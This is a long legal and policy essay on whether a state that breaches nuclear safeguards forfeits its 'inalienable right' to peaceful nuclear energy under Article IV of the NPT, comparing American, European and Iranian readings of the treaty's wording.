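# Does a state that breaks nuclear safeguards lose its right to peaceful nuclear technology under the NPT?

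## The treaty and the words in dispute

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Pandey, in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (2026), counts 191 parties. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are "nuclear-weapon states", which the treaty defines as countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The others joined as non-nuclear-weapon states and promised not to acquire such weapons. Part of what they received in return was Article IV, in which the parties recognise an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and undertake to help one another use it. Peaceful uses include radiation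 therapy for cancer, food preservation and power reactors, which 31 countries now run.

Since the early 2000s, when inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out nuclear work in secret, governments have argued about whether a state that breaks the rules keeps this right. The United States and European states hold that a violator cannot claim the benefit of Article IV. Iran and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, hold that no violation takes the right away. This dispute was one of several that prevented agreement at the treaty's latest Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold about every five years. The conference closed on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported from New York in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

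### Articles I to III, and who enforces them

Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping or encouraging a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. In Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body older than the treaty, and to accept "safeguards" on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Under safeguards, the state reports what uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors check those reports using measurements, samples, seals and cameras. A state can cheat by diverting material it has declared or by concealing material and plants. Article III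 also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

Two technologies, enrichment and reprocessing, cause most of the trouble. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between three and five per cent and weapons need around 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. Reprocessing is the chemical treatment of spent reactor fuel to recover plutonium, which can be used in a reactor or a bomb. A 2015 agreement with the major powers allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent. After the United States left that agreement, Iran went up to 60 per cent, and the IAEA estimated in 2025 that it had 440.9 kilograms at that level, a figure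 Pandey cites.

The IAEA's inspectors report to its 35-state Board of Governors. The Board decides whether a state is in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement, and it can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The Board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, according to the Xinhua report *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), and Iran's representative dismissed the resolution as a political tool. Little of this procedure comes from the NPT itself. In the full text reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin in 1985, the Board appears only in the rules for amending the treaty, and the Security Council only in the clause on withdrawal. Their powers over a violator come from the IAEA's Statute and the UN Charter.

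### Article IV, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 1 of Article IV is a single sentence that opens with the words "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting". A lawyer would call this a saving clause, which governs how the rest of the treaty is interpreted and presupposes that what it saves already exists. Goodman, a State Department official for thirty years, draws that conclusion in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026), writing that the treaty "does not grant this right" but recognises it as part of each state's sovereign right to use natural resources in its own interest. Dan Joyner, a law professor far more sympathetic to Iran's legal position, treats the right in much the same way in Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (2013). The speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under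 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, however, describes a right "granted by Article IV".

If the treaty grants the right, its drafters could attach conditions to it, and a state that breaks those conditions has a weak claim to keep the right. If the right is older than the treaty, suspending the treaty towards a violator would not remove it. But the saving clause governs only how "this Treaty" may be interpreted. It does not block a Security Council resolution under the UN Charter or a supplier's own export legislation, which are separate sources of law.

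Iran's diplomats rely most on the word "inalienable". Pandey gives its ordinary sense as something that nobody can take away or give away. These are separate ideas, because a right that its owner cannot sell or renounce might still be taken from him for cause. Many people, for example, call liberty inalienable and still accept prisons. Pandey points to a 1969 article on this problem by the philosopher B. A. Richards, in which critics of inalienable rights argue that depriving a man of life or liberty would be just in some imaginable cases. So the word alone is not enough to determine whether a violator keeps the right. Even the milder idea, that a state cannot give the right away, is hard to reconcile with diplomacy. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that would renounce enrichment and reprocessing. On a strict view of "inalienable",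 such a country could promise not to exercise its right but could not give it up.

The right belongs to "all the Parties to the Treaty", a phrase that does not require good standing. A state that breaks the treaty remains a party until it withdraws, which under Article X takes three months' notice. Iran is now in that position. On 12 November 2026 its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to examine withdrawal, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that the country is still a member. If the right is part of sovereignty, states outside the treaty have it too, and the phrase only identifies those whom the saving clause protects.

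Article IV refers to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Christopher Ford, a former US official, argues on his website New Paradigms Forum that these words cover nuclear energy in general and not any particular technology. "Peaceful purposes" is even harder to apply because inspectors cannot measure a purpose. In May 2026, Iran's mission to the UN said in a statement carried by TRT World that there is no legal limit on the level of enrichment as long as the IAEA supervises it. A few days earlier, the American delegate had told the other parties that Iran's stockpile had "no credible, conceivable civilian justification" (Yeaw, 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). The two claims are compatible because the mission was describing what the rules forbid, while Yeaw was describing what the material is plausibly for, which matters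 because the right in Article IV depends on purpose.

"Without discrimination" is a promise of equal treatment, though the drafters did not specify among whom. At the least, it means the treaty does not reserve peaceful nuclear energy for nuclear-weapon states or rich ones. Developing countries have long complained that this is not how it works in practice. The United States has accepted plutonium separation in Japan and commercial enrichment in Europe while opposing both in Iran. Whether that is discrimination depends on whether a state's record is a relevant reason to treat it differently. A rule that applies to every violator alike is equal in that all parties are subject to it, but it still treats violators differently from other parties.

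The sentence ends with the qualification "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I binds only the nuclear-weapon states, so for a country like Iran the relevant part is Article II, the promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The grammar allows two readings. The phrase may describe the activities that the right covers, so that a state has a right only to peaceful nuclear work that conforms to Article II. Or it may describe the holder, so that a state has the right only while the state itself conforms. For example, a government might run a reactor that makes medical isotopes and, in another city, a secret weapons workshop. On the first reading, the right never covered the workshop but still covers the reactor. On the second, the government could lose its right to run the reactor because of the workshop. Much of the dispute about violators is over which reading is correct.

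The conformity clause does not mention Article III. This matters because a state can break Article III without breaking Article II. A state that builds an undeclared enrichment hall and uses it only to make reactor fuel has violated its safeguards obligations, but it has not obviously tried to acquire a weapon. In April 2026 Yeaw accused Iran of a "flagrant violation of Article III", citing two separate non-compliance findings in twenty years. Read literally, the conformity clause is not triggered by such findings. Washington has also concluded that Iran's undeclared programme was meant to produce weapons, which would breach Article II, but that is its own judgement, and the Board's findings concern the safeguards agreement. Goodman treats the right as subject to the monitoring that Article III requires, and the case for reading that condition into the text is a large part of the argument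 that violators cannot claim the right.

The only explicit link between Articles III and IV is in Article III, paragraph 3, which limits safeguards rather than the right to peaceful technology. It requires states and the IAEA to apply safeguards "in a manner designed to comply with article IV" and to avoid hampering economic or technological development. Goodman accepts this, but he denies that the paragraph protects a state from penalties once it has failed to comply, or once the IAEA can no longer verify that its programme is entirely peaceful. The paragraph covers how to conduct inspections, but not what follows when a state obstructs them.

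### A freedom and a claim

Under paragraph 2 of Article IV, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", and each has the right to take part in that exchange. Parties able to do so must also contribute to peaceful uses of nuclear energy elsewhere, with regard for the needs of developing countries.

Paragraph 1 therefore concerns a state's freedom to run its own peaceful programme, with its own uranium and engineers, which requires only that others not interfere. Paragraph 2 concerns a claim to cooperation, which a state can enjoy only if others act. The wording differs accordingly. The drafters did not call the claim "inalienable" or expressly tie it to Articles I and II. But the phrase "fullest possible" exchange leaves room for judgement about what is possible, and the export rule in Article III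 limits that exchange directly.

A violation may well affect a state's foreign supplies and its domestic nuclear programme differently. When a state shuts out inspectors, a supplier can stop deliveries without proving that the state has lost any right, and Article III forbids the sale anyway if new material would escape safeguards. Stopping a programme that the state runs at home with its own resources is a bigger step, because other governments need a legal basis for telling it to give up something it was free to do. Iran's enrichment is mainly a case of this kind, since the argument, as Pandey notes, is over an indigenous programme and not over exports.

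### Three questions that often run together

Governments and commentators regularly argue at once about whether the right covers enrichment, whether anyone has a duty to supply technology, and whether a violator loses the right.

The treaty does not mention enrichment. Sokolski and Squassoni, in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel* (2025), infer that there is no right to it. They stress that some countries tried and failed during the negotiations to add a right to the "entire fuel cycle". Goodman agrees that the treaty contains no explicit right to any specific technology, but he finds that it generally permits enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards, as the Johnson administration told both its negotiating partners and the US Senate in the 1960s. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), went further in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, calling for the parties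 to reaffirm "an inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle".

Developing countries argue that the "fullest possible exchange" should mean full access to fuel-cycle technology. Goodman replies that the drafters deliberately left out specific duties. They did not adopt amendments that would have created duties to supply nuclear fuel, and the United States made clear at the time that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override export controls or compel anyone to sell.

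The remaining question, and the subject here, is whether a state that breaks the rules loses the right itself, rather than only the use of it for a time. Answers to the other two questions do not settle this one. Sokolski and Squassoni's argument applies to every non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it complies. If they are right, a violator forbidden to enrich never had a right to do so, and it remains to be decided whether it loses its right to nuclear power and nuclear medicine. If Goodman is right, a party may normally enrich under safeguards, but he thinks a violation can end that permission, because safeguarded work can no longer be presumed peaceful once a state has diverted material or worked in secret. Losing that presumption is not quite the same as losing a right. A state might regain the presumption by opening its plants and accounting for its material, but other states would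 presumably have to restore a forfeited right.

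## The view that violators cannot claim the right

Christopher Ford, then a senior official in the State Department's Bureau of Verification and Compliance, put the American case at length at the NPT Review Conference in New York on 18 May 2005. Iran's secret nuclear work had come to light less than three years earlier, and North Korea had since announced that it was leaving the treaty. In *NPT Article IV*, Ford (2005) rejected the idea of an unconditional right to peaceful nuclear energy, as well as the complaint that a state breaks the treaty when it denies technology to another party.

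### The American argument in 2005

Ford began with the words "in conformity with articles I and II". In his view, a state that joins the treaty accepts the condition that its nuclear activities must comply with those two articles. He extended this condition to paragraph 2 of Article IV, so that a state's claim to cooperation would also depend on its meeting the treaty's nonproliferation duties. Paragraph 2 contains no conformity clause, although he thought the point was clear. Article I, which he also used, supports him better. A nuclear-weapon state may not help another country make a weapon, and one that keeps supplying a government that has a secret weapons programme may be doing that. However, this argument applies only to the five nuclear-weapon states, and it is weak against a violator whose breach has nothing to do with weapons.

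Few governments announce a weapons programme, so Ford listed warning signs. They included undeclared facilities, front companies, fraudulent documents, security beyond what a civil plant needs, and a programme that makes little sense unless it is for weapons. Another was a pattern of Article III violations that looks deliberate rather than careless. He therefore treated such violations as evidence that a state has broken Article II, which, unlike Article III, the conformity clause names. Elsewhere in the speech he linked Article III to the clause more directly, by adding it in brackets after the treaty's own words.

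Ford said that Article IV gives violators no "protection from the consequences of breach", including measures that other states take, jointly or separately, against their nuclear programmes. In Ford's view, suppliers should withhold help if they believe that a state is pursuing weapons or is not in full compliance with its safeguards obligations. Because this test depends on the supplier's belief, a supplier need not wait for the IAEA Board. Ford also wanted nuclear-weapon states to try to stop a violator from using material and equipment connected with a serious breach, and to require it to destroy those items or send them back. This demand goes much further than halting deliveries because it covers things the state already has, some of which it may have made itself.

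Ford named Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as states that had sought enrichment or reprocessing over the previous two decades to support weapons programmes, in violation of the treaty. He concluded that the parties should limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing in general. He backed President Bush's fuel-supply proposal, under which exporters would sell such technology only to compliant states that already had full-scale plants in operation. Even a state with a perfect record could not buy an enrichment plant if it did not already have one. The four cases therefore support caution towards all states, since a civil fuel programme can hide a military one, but they do not show that a state caught hiding one has lost a right. Ford also said that the treaty does not specify whether even compliant states have a right to the full fuel cycle.

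Ford may have wanted to go further. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, a collection he edited, recalls how Washington cleared the speech. As Sokolski understood it, Ford had hoped to deny that countries have any right as such to acquire enrichment and reprocessing technology from others, or even to develop it at home. Ford's superiors approved only the statement that the United States has no duty to supply it. This is one man's memory of an internal argument, but it fits the text of the speech, which is firm about suppliers and much vaguer about what a state may develop itself.

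### What exactly does a violator lose?

The view that violators cannot claim the right can mean different things. Take again the government that runs a reactor for medical isotopes and, in another city, a secret weapons workshop. One possible claim is forfeiture, meaning that its right lapses and it no longer has a right to run even the reactor. A more modest claim, about scope, is that the right never covered the workshop but still covers the reactor. The most modest claim is that the government cannot invoke Article IV to stop other states from cutting off fuel or imposing sanctions, whether or not it still has a right to run the reactor.

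These claims about the right become steadily weaker, but their practical effects do not follow the same order. If only the scope claim is true, the reactor is protected. If the right is no shield, other states may be able to cut off the reactor's fuel, provided they have some legal ground. A defender of the unconditional reading could even agree that the right is no shield, because under that reading a violation does not remove the right but may have other consequences.

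Ford's speech mostly makes the no-shield claim. He did not say that a violator's right had ceased to exist, though some of his phrases sound stronger. He spoke of preserving the right of "NPT compliant parties", which suggests that other parties have less of a right. He also said that states out of compliance "should not receive Article IV benefits", but this is advice to those who provide the benefits. Goodman makes the scope claim when he writes that a nuclear programme that operates in secret, or that involves making or transferring weapons, "is not protected by this right". Baker Spring, whose congressional testimony the Heritage Foundation published, called Article IV a "qualified right", subordinate to a state's duty not to seek a weapon. Spring did not specify whether the right merely excludes weapons work or whether a state that does such work loses the right entirely.

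The claim that the right does not shield a violator is easiest to defend for foreign supply, because even a compliant state cannot insist on a particular delivery, as Spring also told Congress. It is harder to defend for a plant that the violator built itself. Ford included measures against a violator's own programme among the consequences of breach, and he mentioned national and international sanctions, but he did not explain what entitles one state, acting alone, to make another close a plant. Such a measure may still be unlawful even if the right does not protect the violator against it.

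### Reading Article III into the clause

The conditional reading requires the Article IV right to depend on compliance with Article III, because the IAEA Board's non-compliance findings concern safeguards agreements, which Article III requires. Ford assumes this connection in his brackets, and Robert Zarate argued for it in a 2008 essay that Sokolski reprinted. Zarate finds three qualifications on the Article IV right. Two are in the text, "without discrimination" and "in conformity with articles I and II", and he infers the third, conformity with Article III.

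Zarate reasons from Article III, which describes the "exclusive purpose" of safeguards as verifying that a state is fulfilling its treaty obligations, with a view to preventing the diversion of nuclear energy to weapons. For a non-nuclear-weapon state, the main obligation to verify is the one in Article II. If the state obstructs inspectors, nobody can confirm that it conforms to Article II, so Zarate concludes that conformity with Articles I and II "necessarily implies" full conformity with Article III. He comes closer than Ford, Spring or Goodman to saying that the right lapses. He writes that the treaty appears to recognise a state's right only when the IAEA can effectively safeguard its activities and the state complies fully with Article III and its safeguards agreement.

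"Necessarily" seems too strong. A taxpayer who hides his accounts from an auditor breaks the audit rules but may still have paid everything he owed. Similarly, a state might conceal a plant for fear of attack or to protect a supplier, and never intend to build a weapon. Concealment is evidence of a forbidden purpose, and sometimes very good evidence, but it is not proof. Sokolski makes the same inference in his own chapter, where he treats a refusal of safeguards as an implicit violation of Article II. The inference is most plausible when a state refuses all inspection, but most actual violations are less complete.

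Another objection is that the drafters named Articles I and II in Article IV and could have named Article III as well. They can hardly have forgotten it, since paragraph 3 of Article III refers to Article IV by number. When a text lists some provisions and omits a closely related one, lawyers often infer that the omission was deliberate. The drafters may have left Article III out because safeguards violations range from late paperwork to hidden enrichment halls, and a right that depended on perfect compliance would be easy to lose, even for states with no interest in weapons.

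Supporters of the conditional reading can reply that Article III binds non-nuclear-weapon states whatever Article IV provides, so its omission from Article IV does not permit anyone to do nuclear work without inspectors. This is true, but it shows only that breaching Article III is unlawful, which both sides accept, and not that the penalties include losing the right. A better reply is that the parties later wrote "articles I, II and III" when they restated the right in the agreed document of their 2000 Review Conference.

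### Foster's test of purpose

The NPT does not define what it means to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon under Article II, and its negotiators argued about this at length. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1968 that facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show non-compliance. He said that building a prototype bomb would count as manufacture, as would making components that have no use except in a bomb. Placing an activity under safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle the question on its own. James Acton, a physicist, found Foster's explanation in Mohamed Shaker's history of the treaty and published it in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008).

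Foster then gave examples of activities that would not in themselves break Article II. Enriching uranium and stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme were acceptable "so long as these activities were safeguarded under Article III". The same condition applied to plutonium-fuelled reactors, research on metallic plutonium and fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume.

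Foster's testimony helps the conditional reading because it makes inspection part of what keeps enrichment within Article II. A state that enriches in secret cannot rely on his assurance, but its enrichment does not necessarily break Article II. Foster said only when enrichment would be acceptable, and all other cases still depend on the test of purpose. His condition also applies to the activity, not the state, so a government that hid an enrichment plant for ten years and then opened it to inspectors would meet the condition again, unless other facts pointed to a weapon. The testimony therefore fits the scope claim well but gives little support to the view that the right lapses.

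The testimony was one government's explanation to its own legislature, and Acton concedes that an extra paragraph of it hardly settles a question of international law. He also thinks peaceful intent is impossible to determine in practice, which is a serious problem for a test based on purpose. Goodman gives American statements of the period more authority. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted the treaty and decided together how to respond to other countries' amendments.

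Foster's view fits poorly with the rest of Zarate's essay. Besides reading Article III into Article IV, Zarate argues that the treaty promises the benefits of nuclear technology, and that states can withhold the technology itself when it is too dangerous or uneconomic, or when inspectors cannot safeguard it. He models this on the treaty's approach to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and mines. The treaty bars non-nuclear-weapon states from having the nuclear charges, but Article V promises them the benefits through a service that nuclear-weapon states would provide. In January 1968 the Bulgarian delegate said that this arrangement did not deny anyone a right. Zarate would treat enrichment and reprocessing the same way, at least for states that break their safeguards obligations.

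The treaty bans nuclear explosives by name but contains no such ban on enrichment, which weakens the comparison. Zarate cites delegates who wanted to draw the line earlier. In 1966 Alva Myrdal of Sweden described the path to a bomb as a ladder with many rungs and asked which rung the treaty should prohibit. A Burmese delegate answered that it should prohibit the production of fissile material. The negotiators therefore knew of that option, but the final text prohibits the manufacture of weapons, and in 1968 Foster told the Senate that enrichment under safeguards was allowed.

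Zarate is also less severe on violators than his third qualification suggests. Where he proposes to forbid them enrichment and reprocessing, he adds that they should still receive the benefits, presumably as fuel or electricity. But at the end of the essay he speaks only of providing benefits to states "in full compliance". He does not decide whether violators could still buy reactor fuel. If they could neither enrich nor buy fuel, they would lose nearly everything Article IV is about, rather than just one way of using nuclear energy.

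### From the violator's record to the technology

Ford developed a similar position in *Nuclear Technology Rights and Wrongs*, a 2009 paper that Sokolski also reprinted. He describes two camps. One believes that any party may have any nuclear technology short of a weapon, provided that inspectors have access and the use is peaceful. The other, which he calls the "safeguardability" school, treats each request for technology as a policy question. It asks, among other things, whether safeguards would reveal misuse early enough for other governments to respond before the state had a bomb. Ford argues for safeguardability. He thinks it better fits the treaty's negotiating history and structure, since a right to make fissile material would let states use Article IV to undermine Articles I to III.

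Figures in the same collection show why timely warning is a demanding standard. In a 2005 newspaper article, Sokolski and George Perkovich reported that Japan could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium lost track of over about fifteen years at a pilot reprocessing plant. The IAEA judged the shortfall within permissible limits and assumed that the plutonium was stuck in the pipes. They also cited a discrepancy of nearly 30 kilograms at a British plant, enough by their estimate for five crude bombs. At that rate, the Japanese shortfall would be enough for more than thirty.

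Ford's argument makes a state's claim to a technology depend on whether inspectors can safeguard it, so it applies to Japan, which had not violated anything, as well as to Iran. A good record does not create a right to technology that is impossible to safeguard. By the same reasoning, a past violator might have a claim to technology that inspectors can safeguard. A history of deception would presumably count against a state, because inspectors who have been misled once can promise less warning the next time. But it would be one consideration in a judgement about risk, and governments could weigh it differently.

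Ford conceded that the text of Article IV does not rule out the broader view of technology rights and that both interpretations may be "legally available". He claimed only that his was the better one. In a shorter piece that September, *Obama's chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights*, Ford (2009) complained that Washington had sent mixed messages for years, and that an Energy Department publication had even endorsed Iran's interpretation. He agreed with Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, who had just said that Iran had no right to control the full enrichment and reprocessing cycle. His reason was that binding Security Council resolutions required Iran to suspend the work at that time, which in his view did not necessarily show anything about Article IV. Even one of the strongest critics of Iran's position therefore attributed its loss of enrichment to a Security Council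 order under the UN Charter rather than to a forfeiture under the NPT.

### Goodman's presumption

Goodman, writing in 2026, accepts much more of Foster's view than Ford does. His case against violators is that safeguarded work is presumed peaceful, but a state loses that presumption by diverting material or working in secret. The question is then whether its activities comply with Articles I, II and III. Goodman concludes that those articles, not the rights in Article IV, determine whether a particular fuel-cycle activity is permitted.

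This argument brings in Article III more carefully than Zarate's does. A safeguards violation changes what other states can reasonably believe about a program's purpose, and the treaty already limits the right to nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes". The argument therefore does not need to add Article III to the conformity clause or treat every safeguards breach as a breach of Article II. It also allows for degree. A late inventory report barely weakens the presumption of peaceful purpose, while a hidden enrichment plant destroys it. In a 1993 memorandum that Zarate quotes, Eldon Greenberg similarly proposed that the parties should presume an activity is for weapons when it carries great risks, has no reasonable civilian justification and lacks reliable safeguards.

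Goodman and Greenberg, however, propose slightly different things. Goodman describes the loss of a presumption that the state's purpose is peaceful, which leaves the question open and requires somebody to produce evidence. He does not go on to claim that the purpose should be presumed military. That would require the state to clear itself, and it is hard for any government to prove that it has no secret plants. In Iran's case he cites further evidence, including the IAEA's later report on possible military dimensions of the country's programme.

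It is also unclear which nuclear activities would lose the presumption. A state that hid a centrifuge hall has given others good reason to distrust its enrichment programme, but much less reason to distrust a hospital's radiation therapy machines, which are of no use for making a bomb. If the state loses the presumption only where the evidence justifies distrust, it will lose it mainly for fuel-cycle work and keep it for medicine and perhaps power reactors. That falls short of losing its right to peaceful nuclear energy. Goodman also gives no procedure for restoring trust.

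### Did Europe ever claim forfeiture?

European governments did propose such a procedure in 2004 and 2005. France's *Strengthening the nuclear non-proliferation regime* (2004), a working paper for the treaty's parties, called for states to suspend nuclear cooperation with any country for which the IAEA could not give sufficient assurances of peaceful use, and to resume it once the IAEA could. The IAEA Board might call for suspension after a report of serious breaches, non-compliance or an unacceptable risk of diversion, or where the agency could not do its work. Suspension would not be automatic if the state took corrective measures, and the Security Council could make it mandatory for all states. The paper also reaffirmed France's commitment to the right of "all Parties" to civilian nuclear energy, so France evidently saw no conflict between that right and a temporary halt to cooperation.

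The EU adopted the central idea the following spring. The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2005/329/PESC* (2005), which set the members' aims for the Review Conference, committed them to promoting recognition of the right to peaceful nuclear energy "with due regard for Articles I, II and III". Like Ford, it included Article III, but "due regard" is looser than "in conformity with" and does not obviously state a condition. It also called for suspending cooperation until the IAEA could provide adequate assurances, and for a stronger role for the Security Council as "final arbiter" in cases of non-compliance. A working paper from the European Union (2005), dated the same day as Ford's speech, repeated the call and urged Iran to stop developing and operating plants that could produce fissile material. It presented this as a way for Iran to re-establish trust, and did not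 claim that Iran had lost its right.

Of these governments, Britain came closest to supporting forfeiture. In February 2004, Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that states which break their safeguards obligations lose the confidence of the international community. She suggested considering whether they should "forfeit the right to develop the nuclear fuel cycle", particularly enrichment and reprocessing. They could still build and run nuclear power stations, using fuel from countries that honoured their obligations and returning it when spent. This was a proposal for partial forfeiture, which the British government would not have needed to suggest considering if it had believed that violators automatically lose the right under the existing treaty.

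Nine months later Britain, France and Germany signed an agreement with Iran in Paris. Under the text reproduced in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Paris Agreement* (2004), Iran suspended all enrichment and reprocessing activities, including centrifuge manufacture and any production at its uranium conversion plants. The three governments recognised Iran's rights under the NPT, "exercised in conformity with its obligations", and accepted that the suspension was a voluntary measure to build confidence and "not a legal obligation". That is hard to reconcile with forfeiture, because a state that had lost its right to enrich would be obliged to stop.

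The wording was part of a bargain. Iran would hardly have signed an admission that it had no right to enrich, and the Europeans cared more about stopping the centrifuges than about winning a legal argument. But British ministers took the same view at home. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, told the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that Iran had incontrovertibly breached its safeguards agreement. In the same answer, he said that Article IV permits non-nuclear-weapon states, including Iran, to develop a peaceful nuclear energy programme.

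The IAEA's *Communication dated 8 August 2005* (2005) reproduces a long-term settlement that the three European governments offered Iran that month. They reaffirmed Iran's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, exercised in conformity with the NPT, and offered to help create a five-year reserve of reactor fuel in a third country. In exchange, Iran would make a binding commitment to pursue no fuel-cycle activities beyond building and running light-water power reactors and research reactors. Cooperation would depend on Iran meeting its obligations and on the IAEA resolving all its outstanding questions. The three governments were seeking Iran's agreement to limits that forfeiture of the right would have imposed without it.

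None of these documents states that a violator loses the whole right. The European position was that a violator can lose cooperation until it restores confidence, and that it should give up sensitive technology as part of a settlement. The timing leaves some doubt about how far this position extends. The Paris Agreement and the August offer both came before 24 September 2005, when the IAEA Board formally found Iran in non-compliance. The three governments were therefore recognising the rights of a state whose breaches they knew about but the Board had not yet judged.

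## The view of Iran and many Non-Aligned states that the right is unconditional

Iran rejected the European offer of August 2005 within days. Its diplomats have since argued that no accusation can deprive a state of its right to peaceful nuclear technology, and that no state has to bargain for it. In Iran News Daily's *Iran Declares Peaceful Nuclear Energy an "Inalienable and Non-Negotiable Right"*, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, took the strongest position, calling the right "inherent, non-negotiable" and denying that anyone could make it conditional, suspend it or take it away.

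### The case for a right that survives a violation

The argument starts from the claim that the right is older than the treaty. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna wrote in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026) that the treaty "reaffirms" the right, and only an existing right can be reaffirmed. Before 1968, states with uranium and engineers needed nobody's permission to build a reactor. On this view, a violator is like a landowner who breaks the rules of a residents' association. The association may fine or expel him, but it cannot take land that it never gave him.

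The argument that the right predates the treaty works only if states did not agree to make the right conditional when they joined. Before 1968 states were also free to build nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear-weapon states gave up that freedom by accepting Article II. A treaty can therefore end a freedom it did not create, so the age of the right matters less than what the parties agreed to give up. Iran does not always insist that the right is older than the treaty. Its ambassador in New York told the Security Council in a December 2024 letter, which the state news agency IRNA published in full, that the treaty "unequivocally guarantees" the right. The two descriptions are compatible, since many constitutions guarantee rights that their drafters thought people already had.

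Iran's argument is stronger when it relies on what the treaty leaves out. The treaty has clauses on amendment, review and withdrawal, but none under which a party loses its Article IV right. The drafters had an example of penalties for non-compliance in the IAEA's Statute, which governments adopted in 1956. The Statute lets the Board cut off assistance to a state that fails to correct its non-compliance and ask for supplied materials back. The state can also lose its privileges as a member of the agency, but none of these penalties forbids it to run its own peaceful plants. A defender of the unconditional reading can therefore argue that safeguards violations already have remedies, and that forfeiture would be an extra penalty that no government agreed to. In its *Working Paper Presented by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties* (2010), the Non-Aligned Movement likewise asked states to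 resolve safeguards issues "within the IAEA framework".

The conformity clause omits Article III, which also helps Iran. In the December 2024 letter, Iran's ambassador described a right exercised "in full conformity with Articles I and II". Iran's opponents have used the same formula. In July 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed that year's agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The resolution's preamble, as reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Miscellaneous Documents* (2026), recalls the right "in conformity with Articles I and II". The United States, Britain and France voted for this wording ten years after the IAEA Board had found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Their votes are better evidence for Iran's reading than Iran's own statements, but they are not conclusive. The Council may simply have copied the treaty, and the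 same paragraph mentions the need for all parties to comply fully with their obligations.

Another concern is who gets to declare a right lost. Gholamhossein Darzi, an Iranian envoy, told the UN General Assembly that no state can "unilaterally rewrite the Treaty or impose its own political veto", as Mehr News Agency reported. In a working paper for the treaty's parties, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), Iran asked that nobody limit a party's exercise of its rights "based on allegations of non-compliance".

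In April 2026 Najafi accused Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands of breaching their non-proliferation obligations by hosting American nuclear weapons. If a government's belief were enough to cancel another state's right, Iran could declare that Belgium was no longer entitled to run reactors. Belgium would not accept that, and the same objection applies when the United States is the accuser. It also counts against Ford's 2005 test, under which a supplier acts on its own belief, at least if that test were extended from deliveries to the right itself.

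But much of the worry about allegations would disappear if an impartial body had established a violation after hearing the accused state. The argument is therefore a good one for having a fair judge. It does not show that the right survives a violation that such a judge has confirmed, and Iran's working paper does not address that case.

Iran rarely needs to address whether a violator loses the right, because it denies having violated anything. In June 2026 it circulated *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026) to oppose an American and European draft resolution at the IAEA Board. Iran argued that inspections had stopped because of military attacks, and counted at least 17 waves of them between June 2025 and April 2026. It also said that a fifth of the IAEA's verification work had taken place in Iran, which has three per cent of the world's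 nuclear facilities, and that in more than two decades the agency had never reported the diversion of "even ONE gram" of nuclear material.

These arguments are about facts and blame, so a government that fully accepted the conditional reading could make all of them. The point about diversion also covers only one kind of safeguards violation, since hiding a plant is a violation too.

### The condition in Iran's own formula

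Iran and the Non-Aligned states have both included IAEA oversight as a condition in statements defending the right. Iran's UN mission claimed in May 2026 that enrichment has no legal limit "so long as it is conducted under" IAEA supervision, as Gokmen (2026) reported for Anadolu Agency. In 2010 the Non-Aligned states wrote that proliferation concerns "shall not in any way restrict" the right, but in the next sentence they stressed the value of nuclear technology for developing countries, "provided that nuclear activities are subject to full-scope IAEA safeguards". Sasan Karimi, a political scientist at the University of Tehran, defends enrichment as lawful in Tehran Times' *Enrichment under the NPT, JCPOA, and UNSR2231*, but calls access to nuclear technology "contingent on" safeguards.

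No one in this debate openly claims a right to enrich in secret, so the two sides are closer than they seem from their slogans. Foster also made safeguards a condition of enrichment in his 1968 testimony.

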